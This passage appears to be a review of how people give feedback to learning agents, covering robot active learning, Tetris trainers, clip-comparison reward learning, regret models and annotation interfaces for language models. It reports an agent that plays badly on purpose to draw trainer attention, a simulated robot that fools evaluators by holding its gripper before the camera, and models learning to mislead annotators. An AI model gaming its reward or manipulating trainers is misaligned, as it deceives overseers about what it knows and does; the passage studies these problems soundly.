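Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a maxim from management, "you get what you measure". Trainers worked to improve whichever measure they saw, the agent's uncertainty or its score. The feedback fits this explanation, since people with the uncertainty display responded to a wide range of boards, including ones with a high stack in the middle and low edges, which probably taught the agent little about good play. Those who responded more selectively ended up with better agents. In a later simulation, Li and colleagues also found that trainers could be distracted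 into giving poor feedback just to reduce uncertainty.

The trainers' personalities may have affected their agents' performance. Among trainers who saw the uncertainty display, those who described themselves as more empathetic tended to train agents that cleared fewer lines (r = −0.73). They may have wanted to help an agent that seemed uncertain. But this was one of 24 correlations the researchers calculated, and a few strong ones can turn up by chance.

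A designer can still use an uncertainty display if the measure is harder to lower. For example, the bar could fall only when the agent gets better at predicting the trainer's next response, so random key presses would keep it high. A performance display needs a score. Tetris has one, but people often teach an agent because nobody has written down a score for the task.

### When the learner should ask

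An agent can ask about its uncertainty instead of showing it and waiting for a response. Researchers call this active learning because the learner chooses which examples a person judges. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) built active learning into a robot called Simon.

Each paper shape had a color, a form and a size, so a pair had six features. A house was a pink triangle on top of a square, and the other three features did not matter. When Simon sees its first house, each of the six features may or may not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. Simon then looks for a pair that splits these rules as evenly as possible. If it asks about the same pair with only the bottom color changed, the new pair is a house under 32 of the rules and not under the other 32. Either answer eliminates half of the rules, so six such questions are enough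 to reduce the 64 to one.

In the pilot study, Simon had to ask questions without speaking. It pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked toward a group of shapes on the table, and lit up its ears in the color it wanted. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misread them, for example by taking red ears to mean anger. These five needed about 32 minutes on average and taught Simon to an accuracy of 71%. The two who understood the gestures needed 20 minutes and reached 94%. Two other people taught a Simon that didn't ask questions, and they needed 25 minutes and reached 80%.

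Chao and colleagues acknowledge that these groups are far too small to prove anything, but there is a plausible reason why a misunderstood question could be worse than none. The five teachers who misread the gestures seem to have thought that Simon was keeping track of the combinations for them, and 30% of their examples gave Simon no new information. The figure was only 16% for the two teachers without questions, who had to keep track themselves.

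For the main experiment, Cakmak and colleagues gave Simon a voice. It could now say, "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Each of 24 people taught four concepts, one with each of the following rules for asking:

- Simon never asks.
- Simon asks after every example.
- Simon asks only under certain conditions.
- Simon asks only when the teacher invites a question.

All three versions that asked questions learned more accurately and from fewer examples than the silent one. People also preferred them, and found Simon more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions. So even a robot that asks after every example seems better than one that never asks.

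However, *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites this experiment as evidence that constant questions make the interaction undesirable, and it favors questions that the teacher triggers. The pilot study suggests why. Both people who had understood the gestures wanted more say in the lessons. One admitted to wanting to "disobey" Simon and to giving in at times out of pity. The other did whatever Simon asked, stopped keeping track, and then grew skeptical when the questions ended. This teacher ran many tests and added examples that Simon had not requested, just in case. About 12% of this teacher's examples gave Simon no new information. The two people who taught the silent Simon wished it would ask questions.

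If the robot asks questions only when invited, the teacher keeps control but has to notice when a question would help. The pilot study showed that teachers often misjudge how much the learner knows. A sensible compromise is for the robot to signal that it has a question, and to ask without an invitation only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. For example, a robot vacuum can wait until its owner has time to say whether it may go under the crib, but it should ask immediately if it is about to drive over a cable.

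*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a 2025 position paper by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, uses the same distinction between lessons led by the person, lessons led by the robot, and lessons in which either can take the initiative. It bases the choice on how easily the person can be interrupted, how much they have to think about, and how safe the robot is while it waits. It also cites a growing body of research on robots that learn from natural language. Language should prevent most of the misunderstandings that Simon's ears caused, but a robot that speaks fluently can still interrupt just as often.

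### Which questions are easy to answer

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three types of question. A robot that is learning to fold towels could use each of them:

- In a label question, the robot folds a towel and asks whether it did so correctly.
- In a demonstration question, it lays out a crumpled towel and asks the person to fold it from there.
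- In a feature question, it asks whether it matters which side faces up.

A "no" to a label question doesn't show which fold was wrong, unless the robot asks after each one. A demonstration question takes the most work to answer. A feature question can settle a point for all towels at once, but only if the robot and the person share a word for the feature. A person can't say, for example, whether the angle of the robot's fourth joint matters.

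To find out what questions people ask when learning a task, Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 people take the robot's role. Each person watched two recorded demonstrations of a task, such as sorting blue objects into a bin, and could ask the experimenter anything before and while trying it. Over four tasks, which took about 25 minutes, each asked an average of 41 questions. Of these, 82% were feature questions, 14% were label questions and 4% were demonstration questions. Most of the questions could be answered with yes or no. People also pointed at objects or moved them during 62% of their questions. A robot could similarly ask about a joint angle by turning its wrist and asking whether this is allowed.

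The preference for feature questions partly reflects the set-up. The participants could replay the videos at will, so they had less reason to request another demonstration. They also shared a language and a lifetime of handling objects with the person they asked. But a second experiment, in which people taught Simon, gave a similar result from the teachers. Georgia Tech reports that 72% of participants found feature questions the smartest. Participants found label questions the easiest to answer.

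When the person teaching a robot is tired, they may prefer an easy question to the smartest one. Teachers also sometimes ignore questions they consider bad, so a robot that begins with a few pointless questions may get no answers to useful ones later.

### Agents that behave badly to get attention

All of these methods try to get better feedback by telling the teacher something true. In *How humans teach agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues tested two less straightforward methods with Tetris agents.

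The first approach was to hide from people that they were teaching. Knox and colleagues suspected that people who know they are teaching might stop as soon as the agent plays reasonably well. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and told 30 others to critique a recording, but the agent actually learned from both groups. The groups did not differ measurably in how often they responded or in how well their agents played. On both measures, the data favored "no difference" over a difference by a factor of more than four.

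Telling people the truth therefore had no downside. But the students with the supposed recording still saw an agent change in response to their feedback, which annotators of stored clips usually don't see, so the result doesn't mean that teachers and annotators behave alike.

In the second experiment, the agent played worse when its trainer became less attentive. The software tracked how often the trainer gave feedback, weighting each move five times as heavily as the one before it. After a long run of moves with feedback, one move without it lowered this frequency from 100% to 20%, and two in a row lowered it to 4%. As the frequency fell, the agent became more likely to choose a move that it rated as mediocre or bad.

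Thirty students trained an agent that played badly at moments determined by their own attention. Nineteen trained a greedy agent, which always made the move it rated highest. Another 30 trained agents that played badly at moments determined by someone else's attention. Including this third group helped separate the effect of bad play itself from the effect of the agent reacting to its trainer.

The greedy agents learned best, by a statistically significant margin over each of the other groups. Across all trainers, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between groups. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines per game, since a deliberate mistake is hard to spot in an agent that plays badly anyway. In the remaining groups of 10, 16 and 10 people, the agents that reacted to inattention received more feedback than the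 greedy ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). In the article's summary, they state more confidently that the method increases feedback.

Even if it does, the extra feedback did not help. Bad moves may have produced examples that taught the agent to tell poor moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best from the second best. The trainers may also have become frustrated and responded less carefully. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

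Knox and colleagues call the agent's behavior a manipulation, but also suggest that it could count as communication or as a punishment for inattentive trainers. One can defend it by comparing the agent to a pupil who fidgets when the teacher looks away. Influencing the trainer is not objectionable in itself, since good pupils influence their teachers, and Baraka and colleagues even include the robot's influence on what the person does in their definition of interactive robot learning.

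Deliberate mistakes mislead the trainer about what the agent knows. A trainer who sees a bad move assumes the agent doesn't know better, and may spend time correcting something it has already learned. In a house, the mistakes could also break things. The agent could ask for the same attention without misleading anyone by sending a message such as "you haven't rated my last ten moves", and the trainer could refuse.

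Even honest requests can pressure people, as they did the teacher who gave in to Simon out of pity. A designer who makes a robot look sad when its questions go unanswered exploits that pity, even if the questions are real. One test is whether the method would still work if the trainer knew exactly how it worked, as a reminder would.

Designers can also change how much feedback people give, without deceiving them, by rewording the instructions. In the first Tetris experiment, students read that they should press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second, they read that they should do so if they felt it was necessary. Among people who trained identical greedy agents, those given the second wording responded less often.

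### Teaching for longer than an afternoon

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a household robot needs a teacher for years. In the week-long Tetris study, everyone without a display stopped teaching before the agent had placed about 2,800 pieces. Some people with the uncertainty display continued past 6,000.

Users of the chat community typed commands to reward or punish Cobot for what it did on its own initiative. Over five months, they gave about 12 responses per person, or 21 a day in total, whereas a Tetris trainer can give 12 in a minute.

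The average user gives so little feedback that it is hard to tell whether their preferences are stable. The software has to pool responses from many people or rely on the few who respond often. Pooling mixes people who want different things from the agent, while relying on the few gives them control over an agent that everyone uses. An engineer who sees only the total amount of feedback can't tell whether it came from many people or a few, so the software should record how many people respond each month and how often the same person judges the same behavior differently.

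Baraka and colleagues suggest that a robot could choose whom to ask. In one imagined example, a household robot asks the grandfather about cooking and the mother about the car. The robot then needs to ask fewer questions, but it first has to learn who knows what, and the most knowledgeable person may not be the most patient. They also call for long-term studies, because someone who has taught a robot for a year may have learned to teach very differently from a participant in a first session.

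### Adapting the learner or instructing the teacher

When people teach in unexpected ways, a designer can change the learning method to suit them or show them a better way to teach. The work on silence and on the teacher's target policy changed the learning method, so people didn't have to learn a new way to teach. People also may not notice how they teach. Thomaz and Cakmak point out that adults adjust their help to a child's progress without being aware of it.

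An agent that people can teach needs to support other ways of teaching besides feedback, as well as interpret each key press better. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could teach by demonstration, example or feedback, and could also test the learner. Nobody used feedback alone, which is all that an agent with only two buttons would allow. People almost always gave feedback after first teaching in some other way, and many gave it only after a test.

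An agent designed to suit its teachers also needs something to do when they are busy, such as exploring on its own. Thomaz and Cakmak had a robot named Leonardo explore a puzzle box alone and with guidance from nine people. It reached one of the goals after an average of 3.6 actions with guidance, compared with 11.2 alone. But it learned more tasks alone, 10.4 compared with 7.6, including some that no teacher had thought of.

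The second route is to instruct people. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, compared human teachers with the best possible one. Someone who knows what a house is can teach it to Simon in five examples:

1. Show a house. This leaves 64 possible rules.
2. Change all three features that don't matter and show another house. Every rule that requires one of them drops out, and 2³ = 8 remain.
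3. Change one feature that matters and say that the result is not a house. Repeat this for the other two. The number of rules falls to 4, 2 and 1.

Of 24 people who taught Simon without instructions, 22 began with a house, as the perfect teacher would. But only two ever changed all three irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the examples that were not houses were as informative as they could have been. Six of the 24 narrowed Simon's possible rules down to the correct one, and they needed about twice as many examples as the perfect teacher.

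In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon the concept of a house and then the concept of an ice cream. Before the second concept, Cakmak and Thomaz asked half of them to use as few examples as possible and explained the five-example strategy to the other half.

| | No instructions | Asked to use few examples | Given the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who got Simon down to one rule | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
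| Simon's average score over the first five examples (perfect teacher: 0.82) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Seconds per example or test | 10.4 | 11.0 | 18.1 |
| Estimated seconds until Simon classified every pair correctly | 86 | 80 | 56 |

The score combines how many ice creams Simon recognized with how rarely it mistook something else for one. A perfect score is 1. The estimated times apply to teachers who got that far. They were 90% of the teachers without instructions, 70% of those who had to be brief and 90% of those with the strategy.

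Asking people to be efficient mostly made them stop too early. The strategy made a clear difference at the start, and seven of the ten people who received it used the second step correctly. Many had trouble with the third step. After showing that a change of color turned an ice cream into something else, they showed another wrong color instead of moving on to the shape. Only one of the ten finished in five examples. Practice on the first concept may explain part of the improvement over no instructions, but not the lead over people who were only asked to be efficient.

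So people can learn to teach better in a few minutes, at least for a toy concept. But the strategy has to match the learning method. This strategy works because Simon's rules are simple lists of required features. If a manufacturer changed the learning method in an update, it might have to retrain every owner. Instructions that are too demanding can also backfire if they distract people from what they want, so designers should limit them to things that most people can do after hearing them once.

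In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) propose a method in which teacher and learner share the choice of examples, so that the robot helps where their teachers began to fail. People are good at showing varied examples of what they mean, while a robot is good at keeping track of which rules still fit those examples. An owner who wants a robot to set delicate laundry aside could start with a small white silk scarf and a large black silk dress, because the two have little in common besides the silk. The robot could then hold up a cotton scarf and ask whether it belongs in the same pile.

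## Asking people to compare clips of behavior

Simon's teachers chose their own examples and could test the robot whenever they liked. Annotators who compare recorded clips can usually do neither, because the software chooses what they see. New annotators can start after reading a few lines of instructions, but the engineer has to decide how long the clips are, which ones to pair, what to ask about them and how to turn the answers into rewards.

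### The procedure of 2017

Christiano and colleagues established the standard method in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a short description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for a tie and the down key for "can't tell". The software discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

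The reward model predicts a reward for every moment of a clip. If S₁ and S₂ are the sums of these predictions for the two clips, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(S₂ − S₁))

Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the annotators' answers as probable as possible, by minimizing a loss of −log P for each answer. An answer to which the model assigned a probability of 73% adds 0.31 to the loss, and one assigned 27% adds 1.31.

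The formula gives a wrong answer almost no probability when one clip is far better, but people sometimes press the wrong key even on obvious pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of either answer at 95%, which limits how much a single mistake can distort the reward model.

In the robot tasks, each clip contained 15 to 60 steps, and the annotator did not indicate which steps mattered. The reward model has to learn this from many comparisons. This is the credit assignment problem again, but here the timing of the key press does not help identify the steps that mattered.

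Annotators took three to five seconds per pair on average. Each robot task used 700 answers and each Atari game 5,500, which came to between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robot tasks, those answers were enough to train agents nearly as good as those trained on the programmed reward. People's answers were usually 50 to 100% as useful as error-free answers from a program. However, each result with human answers comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight robot tasks.

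The method was most valuable for tasks that had no ready-made reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and that the resulting backflips were less elegant.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on the clumsy behavior of an untrained agent. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally went on endlessly. Showing annotators clips from later in training lets them judge such behavior when it appears.

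### The hand in front of the camera

In one task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object in the clips. The annotators' answers were reasonable given what they could see, and additional annotators would have made the same mistake. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

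The robot didn't need any intention to deceive, although OpenAI describes such an agent as tricking its evaluators. The reward model had learned which images people approve of, and the agent found an easier way to produce them than grasping the object. The fault was in the display, which didn't show annotators whether the robot had grasped the object.

Clips also don't show how much force a robot's motors apply. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize strong forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for this reason. Someone training a real robot would have to display the forces or program the penalty separately, because strong forces wear out motors. An engineer can look for gaps like these by comparing a sample of people's answers with a direct measurement, such as readings from a touch sensor in the gripper.

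### Do people add up the reward?

The formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Suppose the robot vacuum is in a long hallway and receives a reward of -1 for every step until it docks. Two three-step clips both begin five steps from the dock. The robot drives toward the dock in one clip and away from it in the other.

| | Toward the dock | Away from the dock |
|---|---|---|
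| Steps left at the end of the clip | 2 | 8 |
| Reward within the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

The sums are equal, so the formula predicts that half of all annotators will choose the robot driving away. Almost anyone would choose the other one, because it is getting somewhere. Regret captures this by measuring how much worse the robot has done than it could have:

regret = best return from the start − (reward in the clip + best return from the end)

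The best return from any square is minus the number of steps left. Driving toward the dock therefore has a regret of −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0, and driving away has a regret of −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6. The regret model puts these numbers into the same logistic formula, treating lower regret as better, and predicts that 99.8% of people will choose the robot driving toward the dock.

Under the regret model, people's preferences depend on how good the agent's decisions were, not on how lucky it was. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. Regret is closely related to the advantage function that COACH uses, but regret compares each action with the best possible behavior instead of the agent's usual behavior.

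Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested both models on people's answers. Online workers learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Each step costs money, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. The workers drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

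The average loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave. The regret model predicted the answers better than the summed-reward model, but both left most of the variation unexplained. In a separate test that did not depend on the logistic formula, people shown pairs with the same difference in summed reward tended to prefer the route that had improved the van's position more. So they considered where the van ended up as well as what it had earned on the way.

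The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, reward models that assumed regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those that assumed summed reward, while with 180 or more, both always did. But Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs it produced agents that did worse than random driving.

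That model was so fragile because comparing clips of equal length can't show whether the same amount has been added to the reward for every step. If the vacuum earned 1 per step instead of losing 1, both sums in the table would rise by 6 and the prediction would still be 50%. But the best behavior would change, because the robot would now gain by never docking. Knox and colleagues think this is partly why engineers often train with fixed-length episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did. Regret does not have this problem, because a change in the best behavior also changes the regrets.

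The regret model also has drawbacks. The software has to estimate the best possible return under a reward that it is still learning, which takes far more computation than adding up the rewards in a clip. The model also assumes that people recognize the best behavior. An annotator who doesn't know about a shortcut can't penalize the robot for not taking it.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the software interprets their answers as judgments of summed reward. In the hallway, the reward model would ideally learn 0 for a step toward the dock and −2 for a step away. These numbers already take the future into account, so an agent that considers only the next reward would drive straight to the dock. An agent that also considers later rewards would do the same, unless the model's predictions were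 all off by the same amount. If every prediction were 1.5 too high, a step toward the dock would earn 1.5 and a step away would lose only 0.5. The agent could then keep gaining reward by going back and forth, a positive reward cycle, even though no annotator had favored a step away from the dock.

### Teaching annotators to fit the formula

An engineer can also leave the formula alone and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in their 2025 paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They told all participants in advance what everything in the game was worth, then tried to shift their answers toward either summed reward or regret.

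| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each clip's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned to calculate the sum or regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| People had the same training, then judged a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| The question had a different wording | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

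People who saw the numbers used them without being told to. Showing the numbers would rarely be possible in practice, since the software can calculate them only if it already has the reward. Training people is possible, but it roughly doubled the length of a session. In the other game, people who had learned to calculate regret also reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards.

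Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also asked which path had better immediate outcomes, in order to favor summed reward, and which reflected better decision-making, in order to favor regret. In a follow-up with random tunnels on the map, they asked people which path they would prefer to start with, so that they would consider where the van ended up, including by good or bad luck. This unintentionally shifted the answers significantly toward regret, while the wording meant to favor regret had no significant effect. Designers therefore need to test a question on people before relying on it.

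These results come from people who understood the game. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the main wording experiment and 19 of the 49 in the first training experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension test. An engineer who hired crowdworkers and kept everyone's answers would probably get noisier data.

Answers that fit the formula better usually led to better reward models, except when people had been trained to add up rewards. Their answers followed the summed-reward formula closely, but reward models trained on those answers did worse than models trained on answers from people without this training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because the formula can't recover the reward from such answers. Improving the fit therefore helps only if the formula can recover what people want.

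### Correcting an error or changing the measurement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods leave people's underlying reward unchanged and affect only how people express it. This is plausible in the delivery game, where everyone knew the value of a coin and a sheep. If the software is designed for sums of reward and some people report regret, telling everyone which to report removes a misunderstanding. Survey designers do the same when they specify whether "income" means before or after tax.

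In most real tasks, annotators aren't given a list of values, so the question they are asked affects which of their opinions gets recorded. A person can believe that winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing it and also that buying a ticket is an unwise decision, so an answer about outcomes is no more or less correct than one about decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer separately, because together they contain more information than either does alone.

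Training annotators can also remove information from their answers. If they learn to judge the vacuum by counting its steps and collisions, they may stop reporting that it frightens the cat, even though they care about that. Their answers would then fit the formula better, so a better fit doesn't show that the training corrected an error. An engineer could check by including clips that differ only in something the formula leaves out, such as whether the cat is frightened, and seeing whether trained annotators still object.

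The contractors in 2017 also received instructions like these. The researchers told them to choose the clip in which better things happened, to consider only what they saw in it, and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. This steers people toward summed reward, so the success of the 2017 method is weak evidence that people add up rewards without being told to. For a four-legged robot, the researchers also asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which changed what the answers measured. Agents trained on these answers clearly outperformed those trained on error-free answers from a program, apparently because standing upright helps a robot learn to walk.

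### Which clips to show

Clip length affects how much work annotators have to do. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more useful than short ones, but less useful per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow this way. In the robot tasks, single frames worked much less well than clips.

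Some situations need more context than a two-second clip provides. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on people's comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips of it, since it is hard to tell from such a short clip what a game is about.

The software also has to choose which pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and showed people the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. This is a form of active learning, like Simon's questions about the paper shapes. In some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. A large difference indicates that the models are uncertain about a pair, but a person may also find that pair hard to compare.

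An annotator who sees one pair of clips at a time can't notice that the last fifty pairs all required the same judgment. For example, clips from early in training mostly show a walking robot falling over. If people only confirm that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. People also need to compare behaviors such as crawling forward and lying still.

### Comparing groups of clips

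Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that lets people look through all the clips and choose what to compare. It works as follows:

1. The software sorts the clips by how similar the movements are and draws the resulting groups and subgroups as a ring.
2. Gray lines across the ring suggest comparisons on which three reward models disagree. Colored lines show the comparisons that the person has already made.
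3. The person clicks on two groups, watches their clips side by side, removes any that don't fit, and marks the better group.
4. The software converts this answer into pairs of clips. A group of eight and a group of five produce eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once.

Eight clips and five clips could form 40 pairs, but when the researchers used all possible pairs, agents often got stuck with mediocre behavior.

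Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tried this interface and the usual one with single pairs. They spent 21 minutes with each, teaching a one-legged robot to hop to the right.

| | Single pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stored preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained robots | 648 | 1,043 |
| Participants' rating | Easier to use | More efficient and more useful |

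The group interface recorded 86.7% more preferences in the same time and produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases. With so few people, the difference in returns was not statistically significant. One participant found the group interface better for choosing clips but more mentally demanding.

The 86.7% overstates how much more information people gave the software. Marking one group of eight clips as better than another stores eight preferences, but they all come from a single judgment, so one careless click can store eight errors. Kompatscher and colleagues acknowledge that the interface also makes it easier to give a lot of meaningless feedback.

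Their summary also reports that the method increased final returns by 69.34%, a figure from simulations of six tasks in which a program replaced the person. The program chose groups by their true average returns, which a person could only estimate by watching the clips. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the reward models' disagreement did worse than single pairs. Groups chosen by the program did somewhat better than single pairs, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). A group interface can help by producing more preferences per minute or letting people choose more varied comparisons, and the study with real people does not separate these effects.

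Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the interface for fewer than 200 clips per round and for people who have practiced with it. It could suit a doctor whose time is expensive and who can spend half an hour learning it. For a large crowd of short-term annotators, comparing one pair of clips at a time is still safer.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) argues that researchers tend to treat such interfaces as an implementation detail, although the interfaces affect the quality of the data. Shi, who also worked on the group interface, compares six designs, three for agents and three for language models. The newer screens help people reach their answers, but all six designs eventually turn those answers into preferences between two items, the same kind of data the algorithm received in 2017.

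### What simulated annotators leave out

Testing every new learning method on people would take too long, so researchers often use a program to compare the clips instead. The simplest program always picks the clip with the higher total true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of imperfect simulated annotators for testing learning methods.

| Imperfection | How the program answers |
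|---|---|
| Noise | Follows the logistic formula, so it often gets close pairs wrong |
| Mistakes | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Short memory | Counts a moment ten steps before the end of the clip only 35% as much as the last one |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Ties | Calls two clips equal if their sums are close |

The two learning methods tested worked fairly well when annotators skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly when answers were noisy or mistaken. For a simulated four-legged robot, annotators that skipped pairs or declared ties even led to better agents than the perfect annotator. This is a reason to keep the "tie" and "can't tell" keys, although fewer keys would make the screen simpler.

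All five imperfections start from the true sum of rewards within each clip, so the tests can't show whether people judge clips that way. The program that allows ties would rate the two hallway clips equal, while nearly every person would choose the one where the robot heads for the dock. A simulated annotator also can't mistake a hand in front of an object for a grasp, because it uses the true reward instead of the picture. The simulations leave out fatigue during a session and standards that rise as the agent improves. Lee and colleagues tested one imperfection at a time and note that none may exactly match real human behavior.

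Simulated annotators can also make a method of choosing pairs look better than it would be with human annotators. On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues got the best agents by asking about the pairs on which the reward model was least certain, even though more of these pairs were ties. A program compares two nearly equal sums as quickly as two very different ones, but a person may have to watch both clips several times. Judging 700 such pairs could therefore take a person much longer than it would at the three to five seconds per pair that contractors needed in 2017.

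Simulations are therefore useful for ruling out learning methods that fail even with simple errors. Before paying for thousands of comparisons, an engineer can have a few people judge about a hundred pairs that the program has also judged, including some with equal sums of reward but different regret. The engineer should also record how long each answer takes and ask people to explain answers that differ from the program's, since their reasons may reveal a problem with the camera angle, the question or the assumed reward.

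## Collecting judgments on language model answers

Annotators judging written answers decide for themselves how much to read and what to check, whereas everyone who watches a two-second clip spends two seconds on it. The software usually records only which answer an annotator chose, so to know what the choice means, an engineer has to look at the page the annotator saw.

### An annotation task from prompt to click

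Suppose an annotator is comparing two chatbot answers to someone who asked why their robot vacuum keeps stopping on a dark rug. Answer A explains in two sentences that the sensors meant to keep the robot from falling down stairs can mistake a dark surface for a drop. Answer B explains over four paragraphs that the battery is failing, and recommends a replacement. Answer A is right, but the annotator has never owned a robot vacuum and may not know that.

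The annotation page shows the user's question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and two or more answers. The annotator follows instructions on what to judge, such as which answer is more helpful. The page may set a time limit, and annotators who earn a fixed amount per task have a reason to work quickly even without one. At the bottom of the page, the annotator chooses between two answers, rates each one, or ranks several.

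On Anthropic's 2022 page, annotators saw two answers and chose the more helpful one. OpenAI built two pages for InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that Ouyang and colleagues trained the same year. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes both OpenAI pages. On the rating page, annotators scored an answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and filled in further labels about it. On the ranking page, they ranked all the answers to a prompt, which numbered four to nine according to Shi's 2026 article.

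The software then split each ranking into pairs so that the reward model could learn from them with the same logistic formula used for clips. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine.

Ranking nine answers takes much less work than making 36 separate comparisons, but it gives less information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking holds at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices could hold 36 bits. One mistake can also make many pairs wrong. If an annotator believes the story about the battery and puts the worst of nine answers first, eight pairs will be wrong. OpenAI's engineers kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example, which made the reward model less likely to memorize those answers instead of learning what made some of them better.

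### Why ratings and rankings can disagree

A careful annotator can give one answer a higher rating than another but rank it lower when comparing the two. Someone who sees the answers about the rug one at a time might give the long one a 6 for thoroughness and the short one a 5. Seeing them side by side, the same person may notice that they name different causes, consider which is more plausible, and rank the short one first.

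Ratings and rankings also record different information. If three answers deserve scores of 6, 6 and 2, an annotator ranking them has to put one of the first two above the other unless ties are allowed. The ranking yields three pairwise comparisons, which don't show how large each gap is or whether every answer is bad. Ratings preserve the gaps, but people use scales differently, as the workers who scored robot movements did.

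An engineer can have annotators judge a few hundred answers separately and also rank them, then look at the pairs on which the two judgments conflict. If annotators mostly stand by the ranking, they probably noticed something only when they saw the answers together. If they can't say why they ranked one answer higher, they may have seen no difference and chosen only because the ranking required it.

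### Length, confidence and position

Annotators who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite 2023 findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. They also describe a 2023 language model trained with a reward model that had learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The language model learned to write longer, worse answers.

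People have read a lot of chatbot writing since then, and may have become more suspicious of it or more used to it. An engineer therefore needs to measure these effects on the current annotators. To test for position, the software can show some pairs a second time with the answers swapped. An annotator who chooses the left answer both times is responding to its position or guessing. To test for length and tone, an editor can write a longer or more confident version of an answer without adding information. If annotators prefer the new version clearly more than half the time, the reward model will probably learn to give higher scores to padding or a confident tone.

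Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out pairs of answers that differ too much in length. In their experiment, Shi and colleagues dropped pairs that differed by more than 30 words. A laboratory that did the same with its training data would have no judgments on whether a question is better answered in two sentences or four paragraphs.

### Splitting answers into linked claims

Shi and colleagues built DxHF to make the differences between two long answers easier to find. It works in five steps:

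1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, using the original words where possible.
2. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question. The less relevant a claim is, the paler its text.
3. The software draws links between similar claims in the two answers and labels each link with a keyword.
4. The annotator presses a "decompose" button to see the claims next to the full texts, and can point at a claim to highlight related ones.
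5. The annotator chooses one of the two answers, as on an ordinary page.

For the question about the rug, a link could show the claim about the sensors beside the claim about the battery. The annotator would then see immediately that the answers contradict each other, but not which one is right.

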